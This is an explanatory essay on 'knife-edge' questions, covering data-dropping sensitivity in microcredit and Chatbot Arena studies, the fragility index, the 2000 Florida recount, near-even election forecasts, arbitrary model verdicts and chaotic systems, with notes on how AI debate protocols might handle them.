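For a simple average, a point's influence score is its value minus the average, divided by the number of points. The numbers 10, −3, −2, −2 and −1 average 0.4, so the score of the 10 is 9.6/5 = 1.92. The method therefore predicts that the average without the 10 is 0.4 − 1.92 = −1.52. The true average is −2. The prediction has the right sign but the wrong size because one point in five is a large share of the data. With thousands of points, the prediction error from dropping one is usually tiny.

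The output gives the most influential points, the change that dropping them should cause, and the smallest share of the data whose removal should reverse the conclusion. The analyst then drops the listed points and repeats the analysis. If the conclusion reverses, this proves that it is fragile, however rough the approximation was.

### One household in Mexico

Microcredit programmes offer small loans to people whom banks usually turn away. Broderick and colleagues reanalysed seven randomised trials of microcredit, the largest of which covered 16,561 households in Mexico. In that trial, households in areas with more access to loans made on average $4.55 less profit every two weeks than other households, with a standard error of $5.88. Both figures are in dollars adjusted for local prices.

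One household had an influence score large enough to reverse the sign of the difference. The method predicted that dropping it would change the difference from −$4.55 to +$0.40, and rerunning the analysis without it gave the same figure. If the two groups were about equal in size, this household's profit for those two weeks was around $41,000 away from its group's average. It also accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error, which is why the standard error fell to $3.19 without it.

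Dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03, and dropping a different 14 produced a significant loss of $10.96. In Ethiopia, too, dropping one household reversed the sign of the estimated effect.

The trial in Mexico estimated a difference in profits of −$4.55 with a standard error of $5.88, which is compatible with a modest gain or a modest loss. The sign was therefore a knife-edge question even before anyone dropped a household from the data, and the trial had not been presented as evidence that microcredit reduces profits.

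The Oregon health insurance study is a stronger test because its results were precise. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. About a year later, people who gained insurance through the lottery were 9.9 percentage points more likely to say their health was not poor. The standard error was 1.8 points, so the estimate was more than five standard errors from zero. Yet dropping 155 of about 23,400 people, or 0.66%, changed the estimate to −0.3 points, and dropping 219 made it significantly negative.

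Some results held up much better. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican households, reversing the effect on recipients' spending in the last period required removing 6.6% of the data.

One can fairly object that the household in Mexico was real and belongs in the average. Broderick and colleagues do not suggest discarding such points, or the studies that depend on them. They recommend more caution in applying the results elsewhere, because the people a policy reaches always differ somewhat from the people studied. I find this convincing for loans, where a policymaker wants to know about future borrowers. Their argument matters much less for a question about the 16,561 households themselves, where the only issue is whether the records are right.

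### Where the approximation fails

The straight-line assumption works best when the dropped share is small. It can also fail when the result is close to a limit it cannot cross. Broderick and colleagues used a more complex model to estimate how much the effect of microcredit varies between countries, a quantity that cannot be negative. They looked for the 0.5% of the data whose removal would lower the estimate most, but dropping those points raised it.

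A more common problem is masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another. If two extreme points pull a regression line the same way, dropping either may change little because the other still pulls the line. Adding up their separate scores then understates the effect of dropping both. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, showed that masking can hide fragility even in a regression with one explanatory variable. Of the methods they compared, the only one that passed all their tests drops the most influential point, reruns the analysis to find the next, and repeats.

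But that method can't undo an early choice. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential group of three. The step-by-step method removes that point first, so it cannot find the right group. The paper also presents an exact method for regressions that estimate one effect, which handles a million data points in under a fifth of a second. It confirmed that removing one household reverses the sign in two of the seven microcredit trials, and found that removing 15 is enough in every trial. The original approximation had needed 16 in Mongolia.

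None of this shows whether the influence of a few points is suspicious. Household profits vary so much that even an honest sample will often contain a household with enormous influence. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) therefore compares the largest influence in a data set with the largest expected from chance. If the data contain many extreme values, a very influential household may be unremarkable.

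In a debate, a list of influential points would help the challenger decide what to question. For a claim about the sign in Mexico, the challenger could start with the household that decides it, and the judge could check that household's accounts. If those were correct, the challenger would have to move on to less influential households. By the rule for weighted sums, ρ is at most about 83 for the Mexican trial, however unevenly profits are distributed. If the challenger drew households in proportion to their influence, a false claim that rested on wrong records would therefore be exposed about once in 83 checks. That is far fewer checks than going through every household, but the method works only if the debaters agree on the question and the judge can tell a correct record from a wrong one.

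### Votes on language models

The same method works on rankings. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. The site scores each model's strength so that the differences between scores fit the votes as well as possible.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 57,477 of these votes from a few years ago. Dropping two votes changed which model came first, dropping three changed the top five, and dropping one changed the top ten. Both contenders for first place were versions of GPT-4, though the paper is inconsistent about which one led.

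In both votes that decided first place, a user had preferred a far weaker model's answer to GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which predicted that a typical user would have chosen GPT-4's answer both times. That makes the votes look like mistakes, but it is not a good reason to drop only these two, because an analyst would have to apply the same test to all 57,477 votes, including odd ones that helped the other contender.

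Dropping votes at random had a much smaller effect. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, or about 575, the leader stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. First place there was still close to a toss-up. On a related site for models that read images, dropping a random 1% never changed the leader, but dropping 28 well-chosen votes out of 29,845 could.

Narrow margins explain most of the difference in how easily rankings flip. When Huang and colleagues removed every comparison involving the runner-up on Chatbot Arena, unseating the leader required dropping 38 votes rather than two. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much sturdier, and changing its leader required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes. The order of two nearly equal versions of GPT-4 hardly matters to someone choosing a model, though it matters more to a company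 that advertises first place.

### The fragility index

Medical researchers have a simpler measure, the fragility index, for trials that record whether each patient had an event, such as death. It is the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a statistically significant result to lose its significance. Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024), in *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, trace the index to a 2014 paper by Walsh and colleagues.

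Suppose 9 of 100 patients die on the standard treatment and 1 of 100 dies on a new one. By the usual test (Fisher's exact test), chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 1.8% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff, so the result is significant. If one more patient on the new treatment had died, the figure would be 5.8% and the result would not be significant, so the trial's fragility index is 1.

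Low fragility indexes are common. *The weakness of fragility index exposed* reports that the median index in different fields of medicine ranges from 2 to 26, with a middle value of 4. The median was also 4 in *The Fragility of Statistically Significant Results in Randomized Clinical Trials for COVID-19*, which covered 47 trials. It was 119 for the five vaccine trials and 2.5 for the 36 drug trials. In the 12 trials that lost track of more than 10% of their patients, the median was 3.5, so the unknown outcomes of a few missing patients could have changed the verdict.

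The main criticism is that the index adds little to the P value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone. Carter and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment always had the same true effect. The index rose with the number of patients and fell as the P value rose, so it was not measuring how well the treatment worked. In the example above, having 1,000 patients in each group with the same death rates would raise the index from 1 to more than 50, although the apparent benefit would be identical.

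I think the criticism is right about what the index measures. A low index shows that a trial's P value is close to the conventional 5% threshold. Whether a P value is below 5% can be a knife-edge question even when the treatment probably works. In the small trial, one extra death would have changed the label from "significant" to "not significant", but 2 deaths against 9 would still have been evidence of a benefit. A single patient could decide a debate about the label, so it is better to debate whether the treatment works, where evidence from other trials can also be used.

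### The Florida count of 2000

On 7 November 2000, about 6.14 million people in Florida voted in an election that would decide the US presidency. Officials counted 5,963,110 votes for president and certified that George W. Bush had beaten Al Gore by 2,912,790 to 2,912,253. The margin was 537 votes, or 0.009% of those counted.

The voters had already marked their ballots, so the uncertainty was about how to read them. Machines had rejected about 175,000 ballots because they detected either no vote for president (undervotes) or more than one (overvotes). Many were punch cards, on which voters had to push out a small rectangle of card called a chad. Some voters had left the chad hanging by a corner or had only dented it.

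Florida's highest court ordered a statewide hand count of the undervotes. The US Supreme Court stopped it, and on 12 December it ruled in *Bush v. Gore* that the recount treated voters unequally because Florida had no uniform standard for a valid vote. Five of the nine justices concluded that there was no time left to fix the problem.

In 2001 the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago examined the rejected ballots for a group of news organisations. Its reviewers recorded what was on each ballot without deciding whether it was a vote, so the news organisations could work out the result under different rules:

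| Ballots added to the count | Standard for a valid vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None (the certified result) | | Bush by 537 |
| All rejected ballots in the state | Each county's own standard | Gore by 171 |
| All rejected ballots in the state | Chads fully punched out | Gore by 115 |
| All rejected ballots in the state | Any dent or mark | Gore by 107 |
| All rejected ballots in the state | At least one corner of the chad detached | Gore by 60 |
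| Those the counties would have counted under the court's order | Each county's own standard | Bush by 493 |
| Those in the four counties where Gore had asked for a recount | Each county's own standard | Bush by 225 |

In this review, the winner depended on which ballots counted. In an earlier review by the *Miami Herald* and *USA Today*, which looked only at undervotes, the standard for a valid vote could also change the winner. Bush won by 1,665 votes if every dent counted as a vote, and Gore won by 3 if only clean punches did.

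Random misreadings could not easily have reversed the certified result. If machines had wrongly rejected one valid ballot in a thousand, regardless of the candidate, they would have lost about 6,000 votes, but the two candidates' losses would typically have differed by only about 80. Errors that favoured one side could have reversed the result much more easily. A net advantage for Gore of about 0.3 percentage points among the 175,000 rejected ballots would have been enough to make up his 537-vote deficit, and he could easily have had that advantage if the worst machines were in counties that favoured him.

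### Why single ballots do not settle the total

Suppose a prover publishes its reading of every counted ballot and claims that Bush won. The debate then narrows from the state to a county, a precinct and a single ballot, which the judge inspects. If the prover misreads one ballot in 10,000, an honest list still contains about 600 mistakes. A challenger with its own readings can easily find one, so an honest prover would lose if a single mistake were enough. But if the organisers forgive single mistakes, a dishonest prover can move 269 of Gore's votes to Bush, which is enough to turn a 537-vote loss for Bush into a win.

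A dishonest challenger has an equally easy task. As with the 50 papers, it can spread its doubt across all of Bush's 2.9 million ballots by claiming that exactly 269 of them belong to Gore, without identifying which. Under that claim, each ballot still has a 99.99% chance of being correct.

Sampling works better, but only for some of the ballots. If neither the judge nor an honest prover ever misread a ballot, a random sample of about 32,500 of Bush's ballots would have a 95% chance of including at least one of 269 false ones. If honest errors occurred at a known rate of one in 10,000, the sample would need about 182,000 ballots to detect the false ones as reliably. If the organisers did not know whether that rate was one or two in 10,000, no sample would be large enough.

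The rejected ballots are harder still to check by sampling. If one in seven contains a readable vote, the organisers would have to read about 95% of the rejected ballots to confirm a final lead of 60 votes for Gore with 95% confidence, and about 70% to confirm a lead of 171.

Sampling can't settle whether a dented chad counts as a vote. If a debate ends with one dented ballot, the judge has to choose a rule, and the same rule applied to tens of thousands of other ballots could decide the presidency. A judge in another debate might choose a different rule. Similar ballots would then be counted differently, which is the defect the Supreme Court objected to in Bush v. Gore.

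A full count under a rule fixed beforehand avoids this. Officials first write down what counts as a vote and which ballots they will examine, then read all of them by that rule. Setting the rule first matters because each side can then only guess which rule it needs, and may guess wrong, whereas afterwards it would know. Gore's lawyers argued for counting dented chads, but in the newspapers' review of undervotes, that rule helped Bush most.

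Debate can still be useful before and after such a count. Before it, two AI systems could argue about which rule best reflects what voters intended, which does not depend on the 537-vote margin. Afterwards, they could argue about whether a particular county followed the rule, which a judge can often check from the county's records. The total has to come from reading the ballots, and even a careful full count will contain some errors. If two counts under the same rule differ by 100 votes, they cannot establish a lead of 60, and the law has to determine which count is final.

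## Forecasts near even odds

Before an election, forecasters can only estimate each candidate's chance of winning. They can estimate how large that chance is, or say whether it is above or below 50%. Only the second question is knife-edge. If the evidence supports 52%, a forecaster who says 50% is only two percentage points off on the first question but hasn't answered the second.

### What two percentage points are worth

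Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance is 52%, a forecaster who says p can expect a score of

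0.52 × (1 − p)² + 0.48 × p² = 0.2496 + (p − 0.52)²

The first term, 0.2496, comes from luck that nobody can avoid, and the second is the cost of being wrong about the chance.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.2496 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.0004 |
| 48% | 0.2512 | 0.0016 |
| 60% | 0.2560 | 0.0064 |
| 70% | 0.2820 | 0.0324 |

Suppose an event has a 52% chance of happening. A forecast of 48% is on the wrong side of one half, but its expected penalty, compared with forecasting 52%, is only a quarter of the penalty for forecasting 60%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected penalty for forecasting 50% is 0.0004. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best AI model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. That gap is 50 times the penalty for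 forecasting 50%.

Forcing a yes-or-no answer does not help. On questions where the likelier outcome has a 52% chance, someone who always picks that outcome is right 52% of the time, and no other way of choosing does better.

When a chance is near one half, it takes thousands of past results to show which side it is on. Suppose an analyst accepts a 5% risk of seeing a lead that does not exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. Telling 52% from 50% then takes about 3,900 independent repetitions, or about 4,900 if the analyst must also allow for a chance below 50%. The United States has held 60 presidential elections. Even if they had all been repetitions of the same contest, they would reliably reveal a lead only if the chance were about 66% or more.

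Scoring rules have the same limit. If one debater says 52% and another says 48%, the first gains an average of 0.0016 per question over the second, but each result shifts the difference between their scores by 0.04 in either direction. It again takes about 3,900 questions to see who is better.

Most events happen only once, so forecasters check themselves on many different events. In *538's final forecasts for the 2024 election* (Morris, 2024), the forecasting site 538 rated 66 seats in the House of Representatives as less than solid for either party, and expected the less favoured party to win 14 of them. If the less favoured party had won 2 or 40, the probabilities would have been badly off. But this only tests the probabilities as a group, so a forecaster can pass while being a few points wrong about any one seat.

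### The 2024 presidential election

To forecast a presidential election, a model starts from the polls, adds random polling errors, works out who wins each state, and repeats this thousands of times. In 538's last run before the vote of 5 November 2024, Kamala Harris won 50.33% of the simulations, Donald Trump won 49.45%, and the rest were ties. 538's G. Elliott Morris wrote that small changes in the polls or the model's settings could easily move these figures by a percentage point.

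Nate Silver, the founder of 538, ran 80,000 simulations. Harris won 40,012 of them, according to a passage from his newsletter quoted in the newspaper Dawn. Trump won 39,718 outright, and 270 ended in ties that the House would probably have decided in his favour. Liu (2024) pointed out in *Nate Silver's final forecast* that a tossed coin lands on heads 50.5% of the time, a bigger edge than Harris had.

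Harris won only 12 more simulations than half, which is far too few to show which candidate the model favoured. Chance alone moves a count like this by about 140 from one run to the next. Silver would have needed about 70 million simulations to find out which candidate his model favoured, and that still would not have shown who was more likely to win the election.

The polls themselves were just as close. Morris gives 538's final averages for the seven swing states, which can be compared with the results:

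| State | Electoral votes | Final polling average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | Harris +0.2 | Trump +1.7 |
| North Carolina | 16 | Trump +0.9 | Trump +3.2 |
| Georgia | 16 | Trump +0.8 | Trump +2.2 |
| Michigan | 15 | Harris +1.0 | Trump +1.4 |
| Arizona | 11 | Trump +2.1 | Trump +5.5 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | Harris +1.0 | Trump +0.9 |
| Nevada | 6 | Trump +0.3 | Trump +3.1 |

If every polling average had been exactly right, Harris would have won with 270 electoral votes, the smallest possible majority. Instead Trump won all seven states and beat her by 312 to 226. The polls had underestimated him in all seven by an average of 2.3 points, less than the 3.8-point error that 538 had told readers to expect.

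A modest error could produce such a lopsided result because states share polling errors. If pollsters reach too few of one candidate's supporters in Michigan, they probably reach too few in Wisconsin too. If all seven states were dead even and their errors were independent, one candidate or the other would win all seven only once in 64 elections. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would happen once in four. Before the vote, Morris had shown readers that a shift of 4 points towards Harris would give her 319 electoral votes, and the same shift towards Trump would give him 312. The Princeton Election Consortium's *A final snapshot and House prediction* also predicted a less close result than the polls implied, in one direction or the other.

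### Why the result does not show who argued better

In a debate on the eve of the vote about which candidate was more likely to win, the side arguing for Trump could have said that polls overestimated Democrats by 3 to 4 points in 2016 and 2020. The side arguing for Harris could have answered that polls overestimated Republicans by 2.5 points in 2012, and that pollsters change their methods after a miss. 538 treated an error in either direction as equally likely. The judge would have had the same evidence on 4 November whichever candidate the error turned out to favour, even though the first argument looks prescient after the result.

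One result is also weak evidence about which forecaster had the better probability. MNI's *US elections DDHQ leans slightly to Trump in final forecast* listed several forecasts. The Economist gave Trump 43%, Silver 49.6%, and the smaller outfit CNalysis 29.5%. Betting markets had him above 60%. If someone had thought Silver and The Economist equally likely to have the right number, Trump's win should move those odds only to 54–46 in Silver's favour. Starting from even odds between Silver and CNalysis, it should move them to 63–37. If one debater said 52% and another said 48%, and the event happened, the odds would move from even to 52–48 in favour of the first.

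The size of Trump's victory adds hardly any evidence about whether 50% was the right forecast, since a sweep by Harris would have been about as unsurprising. Silver later described the outcome as a textbook case of a normal polling error, and noted that Trump had won with the map that came up most often in the simulations. This is some evidence that he modelled the shared polling errors well, but it does not show that 50% was a better number than 45% or 55%.

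For the same reason, organisers should not train debaters by rewarding whichever side turns out to be right, at least on near-even questions. If the true chance of an event is 52%, the side with the weaker case gets the reward 48% of the time.

### How far good forecasters differ

Forecasters in 2024 saw nearly the same polls, but their estimates of Harris's chance of winning ranged from just under 50% at Decision Desk HQ to almost 70% at CNalysis. A simplified model shows how little they had to disagree about the polls to produce this range. Suppose the election depended on Pennsylvania alone, where Harris led by 0.2 points, and that polling errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 3.8 points. Her chance of winning is then about 52%, and each extra point of polling lead adds about 8 percentage points. In this model, The Economist's 56% corresponds to a Pennsylvania lead of 0.7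 points, and CNalysis's 69.8% to a lead of 2.5. MNI suspected that CNalysis had relied heavily on one striking poll from Iowa. Split Ticket's *Our Final Forecast* (2024) put Harris at 53% and described this as little different from 47%.

Forecasts of which party would control the US Senate after the November 2026 elections were just as close but varied more. Democrats needed 51 seats because the Republican vice president breaks ties. Solid Purple's *Senate Forecast* (2026) gave each party exactly a 50% chance in September. Call the Map's *Senate forecast* (2026) gave Democrats a 55% chance on 26 October, based on 100,000 simulations. Democrats won exactly 51 seats in 10.8% of the simulations, so winning one seat fewer in each of those would have cut their chance to 44%.

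By the eve of the vote, three other forecasters all favoured the Democrats, with Silver's newsletter giving them an 81.5% chance, VoteHub 68% and Decision Desk HQ 65% (Stevenson, 2026, *Final Polls Reveal Democrats’ Chances of Flipping the Senate*). A debate about which party was more likely to win would have been easy by then, but the exact probability was still in doubt and mattered more to the score. If 68% was right, answering 81.5% worsened the expected score by 0.018, about 45 times as much as answering 50% when the right probability is 52%.

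Such disagreement also occurs outside election models. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) covered 166 geopolitical questions and found that individual experts sometimes disagreed strongly even when a question was about to close.

AI systems can agree with each other much more closely than human forecasters do without being more accurate. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a language model made economic forecasts while playing many different personas. The middle half of the personas' forecasts usually lay within 0.001 percentage points of each other, compared with 0.17 points or more for human forecasters. The two groups' errors were often about the same size. If two copies of one model both forecast a 52% chance, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the chance is above one half.

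### AI forecasters in 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten leading bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, using a score on which zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots individually.

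Which team is better has itself become a knife-edge question. In the spring, the bots' score on the 99 questions both teams answered had a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Judging by the width of that interval, Metaculus would need about 1,300 questions to confirm a true gap of 1.25 points.

A second comparison, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts are old, however. *ForecastBench* (2024) reports that 39 superforecasters supplied about eight forecasts per question, and the benchmark still compares AI systems with an extrapolation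 from their median. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares AI's recent tournament placings to exhibition results, though he thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

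Better forecasters can make some near-even questions easier, because an even chance often reflects missing information. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, says its AI agent read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Someone who has not seen such results may reasonably say 50% when a better-informed forecaster says 90%. But once a forecaster has used all the available evidence, more skill cannot make the question easier. For some events, such as the weather several weeks ahead, no practical amount of extra data would help much.

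### How many forecasts fall between 40% and 60%

Near-even forecasts are probably a minority in forecasting tournaments. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), experts hired by Metaculus had a median Brier score of 0.0225 over 157 questions. A forecast with that score is 15 percentage points from the outcome, so on half the questions the experts gave roughly 85% or more to what happened. At most half of their forecasts were between 40% and 60%, and the share may be much lower.

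538's House forecast gives a tighter limit. A seat in the 40–60% range has at least a 40% chance of going to the less favoured party. Since 538 expected 14 such upsets among its 66 less certain seats, at most 35 of them could have been in that range, or 8% of the 435 House seats. Similarly, Solid Purple rated 3 of the 35 Senate races of 2026 as toss-ups.

Forecasts for individual seats are seldom close, but the few close seats can decide control of a chamber, which is what most people ask about. 538 gave Democrats a 51% chance of controlling the House, and Solid Purple put control of the Senate at exactly even odds.

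### Equally accurate models, different verdicts

Automated decisions about people raise the same difficulty. A bank that lends only to applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying has to decide whether each applicant's chance meets that cutoff.

A model's answer can depend on which records happened to be in its training data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, which is roughly the chance that two models trained on different random samples of the data would give the same person the same verdict.

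Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cutoff is 50, and retraining typically moves a person's score by 5 points either way. Two models will then give the same verdict 96% of the time for an applicant whose average score is 60, 73% of the time for one at 55, and 50% of the time for one at 50. Across all applicants, the two models will disagree on about 6% of cases, or about 11% if retraining typically moves scores by 10 points.

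Both models can still be equally accurate, because approving and refusing are right about equally often among applicants who repay about half the time. Comparing accuracy therefore does not show that the models reject different people. Cooper and colleagues argue that using some further criterion to choose between the models only moves the arbitrariness into the choice of model.

One proposal is to combine many models and decline to give a verdict when they disagree too much. Cooper's 2024 dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, explains that for some people the models' predictions vary so much that the decision is effectively arbitrary. A bank could then ask those applicants for more documents or have a person look at the file. The rule needs its own cutoff for how much disagreement is too much, and some applicants will fall near that cutoff as well. But a mistake there delays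 an applicant or leads to an unnecessary review, which is usually less serious than a wrong refusal.

A debate about one refused applicant could use the same test. If the challenger shows that half of the equally accurate models would have approved the loan, the prover cannot honestly defend the refusal as the better prediction and can defend only the bank's rule for deciding such cases.

### Defending a range

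Debate is much better suited to estimating a probability than to deciding which outcome is more likely, because small errors in the evidence cause only small errors in the estimate. In the simplified Pennsylvania model, an error of 0.2 points in the polling average is enough to change which candidate is more likely to win. The average would have to be wrong by about 1 point to push Harris's chance above 60%, and by about 1.4 points to push it below 40%. A prover who claims that her chance is between 40% and 60% therefore has some room for error on both sides.

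The challenger can still contest many points, and a judge can check many of them. The debaters could argue about whether the prover averaged the polls correctly, how large polling errors were in past elections, or how much weight one Iowa poll deserves. They would find it harder to argue about how strongly polling errors are correlated across states, because there are few past elections to learn from.

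Organisers could set this up as two debates, one on whether the chance is at least 40% and one on whether it is at most 60%. If the true chance is 59%, the second debate becomes knife-edge. They could reduce this problem by debating a series of thresholds, such as 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Debates about thresholds far from the true chance should be reliable, and one wrong verdict about a threshold near it would shift the range by a step rather than reverse the answer.

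The organisers cannot make the range as narrow as they like. When competent forecasters with the same polls differ by 6 points or more, and a prover claims 49% to 51%, the correct forecast could plausibly lie beyond either end. A very wide range, such as 0% to 100%, is safe but useless, so the rules have to reward narrower ranges while penalising those the evidence does not support.

A range is enough for some decisions but not others. Suppose that in 2024 a company could spend $1 million on preparations to avoid losing $10 million to new tariffs if Trump won. Preparing is worthwhile if his chance of winning is above 10%, so a range of 40% to 60% is enough to decide. If preparing costs $5 million, the cutoff is 50%, which is inside the range, so the company can't tell which choice is better. But as long as the chance really is between 40% and 60%, the wrong choice costs the company at most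 $1 million on average.

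## Outcomes of chaotic systems

Chaotic systems are hard to predict even though chance plays no part in them. Their present state determines what they will do, but nobody knows that state exactly, and a tiny error in measuring or rounding it soon grows large enough to ruin the forecast.

### How quickly a forecast fails

While an error is small, it grows by a roughly constant factor per unit of time. If the error at the start is δ₀, the error after a time t is about

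δ(t) = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate, or Lyapunov exponent. The forecast fails when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can accept. Solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

T = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ

The starting error appears only inside the logarithm, so making a measurement a thousand times more precise adds the same extra prediction time, ln(1000)/λ, however precise it was before.

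Sommerer, in *The End of Classical Determinism*, works this out for a particle that moves between two valleys while friction slows it and a regular force pushes it back and forth. Its growth rate is 0.135, so a small error doubles about every five units of time, or a little less than every two pushes. If the forecast fails when the error reaches 1, roughly the size of a valley, the horizons are:

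| Error at the start | Horizon in time units | Horizon in pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 136 | 48 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 188 | 66 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 239 | 84 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 290 | 102 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 341 | 120 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it and adds 18 pushes to the horizon. Beyond the horizon, the forecaster knows only that the particle is somewhere in its usual range.

A chaotic system can still be easy to forecast if errors grow slowly. Errors in predicting the planets' orbits grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, only once in roughly 5 million years (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020, *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*). Chaos therefore has almost no effect on a forecast of where Mars will be next spring, and a thousand times more precision would extend the planetary forecast by about 35 million years.

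### Which valley the particle ends in

Many questions don't require the particle's exact position, only, for example, which valley it will settle in. The starting points that lead to one valley form its basin of attraction. Sommerer compares basins to the continental divide in North America, where rain on one side flows to the Atlantic and rain on the other to the Pacific. Here the margin is the distance from the starting point to the nearest point with a different outcome. The question is knife-edge when the measurement error is at least that large.

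Without the regular push, the boundary between the two basins is a smooth curve. The uncertain starting points form a thin band along it, and halving the measurement error halves the band's width. With the push, the boundary becomes a fractal, with new strips of both basins visible at every magnification. Reducing the error still shrinks the uncertain area, but a forecaster then has to tell finer strips apart.

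Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) expressed this as a power law. The share f of starting points whose outcome is uncertain when the error is ε falls as

f(ε) ∝ ε^α

where α, the uncertainty exponent, is 1 for a smooth boundary and lower for a fractal one. It equals the dimension of the space of starting points minus the dimension of the boundary. To see why, cover the boundary with small boxes of side ε. If the space has dimension D and the boundary has dimension d, covering it takes about ε^(−d) boxes. Each box fills a share ε^D of the space, so together they fill ε^(D−d). A smooth curve in a plane has dimension 1, which gives α = 2 − 1 = 1. The boundary for the pushed particle has dimension 1.15, which gives α = 0.85.

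The table shows how much more precise a measurement must be to reduce the uncertain share:

| α | To halve the uncertain share | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.85 | 2.3 times | 15 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.01 | about 10³⁰ times | 10¹⁰⁰ times |

Suppose α is 0.2 and 10% of starting points are uncertain when the error is a millimetre. Halving that share requires reducing the error to about 0.03 millimetres, and cutting it to 1% requires reducing the error to 10 nanometres, about the width of a hundred atoms. Real models can have exponents this low. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, a 2025 paper, describes a mathematical model of linked nerve cells in which cutting the uncertain share to a tenth requires about 400,000 times the precision.

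Researchers can estimate α by computer without drawing the boundary. In the usual method, described in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics* (Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán, 2009), they run the system from a random starting point and from two more points, a distance ε to either side. The starting point is uncertain if the three runs do not all end the same way. Researchers repeat this for many starting points and several values of ε to measure how fast the uncertain share falls as ε shrinks.

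McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical systems of this kind, and Aguirre and colleagues list examples from driven pendulums to models of predators and prey. But α describes only how the uncertain share shrinks, and that share may be small to begin with. Even with the push, large areas around each valley contain no uncertain points, so a rough measurement there is enough to predict the valley.

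### When more precision hardly helps

The smallest exponent in the table comes from a variation on the same particle. Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott let it move sideways as well, in a landscape that is symmetrical about its centre line. Each basin then contains holes on every scale that belong to the other, and mathematicians call such basins riddled. However close two starting points are, they may lead to different valleys, as if water spilled anywhere along the Atlantic coast might flow to the Pacific.

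With an exponent of about 0.01, measuring the starting point ten billion times more precisely reduces the uncertain share by only about a fifth. (Sommerer gives a quarter, but the exponent is too small to measure accurately.) Every starting point has a margin of zero, so no measurement can make the outcome certain. One outcome can still be very likely, because nearby starting points that lead to a different outcome may take up little of the surrounding space.

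The mathematician James Alexander came across riddled basins when a computer plot seemed to show two attractors, the sets of states on which the motion settles, crossing each other. He and his collaborators proved that the basins were real. Some colleagues suspected that the effect depended on an unusual feature of his equations, so Sommerer and Ott looked for it in ordinary mechanics and found it in 1993. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory later produced it in an electronic circuit. Riddled basins usually require some symmetry, which makes them rarer than ordinary fractal boundaries. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) reports them outside physics, in an ecological model.

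### Which of three stars escapes

After three stars of similar mass pass close to one another a few times, one usually gains enough speed to escape, and the other two remain as a pair. Newton's laws and the starting positions determine which one leaves.

Trani, Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos*, simulated an encounter between three bodies a million times. Two bodies of 15 and 17.5 solar masses circled each other, and a third of 12.5 solar masses fell towards them from 100 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Only the tilt of the pair's orbit and the pair's starting position on it varied between runs. The lightest body escaped in 43% of runs, the middle one in 30% and the heaviest in 27%, so always guessing the lightest would be wrong more often than right.

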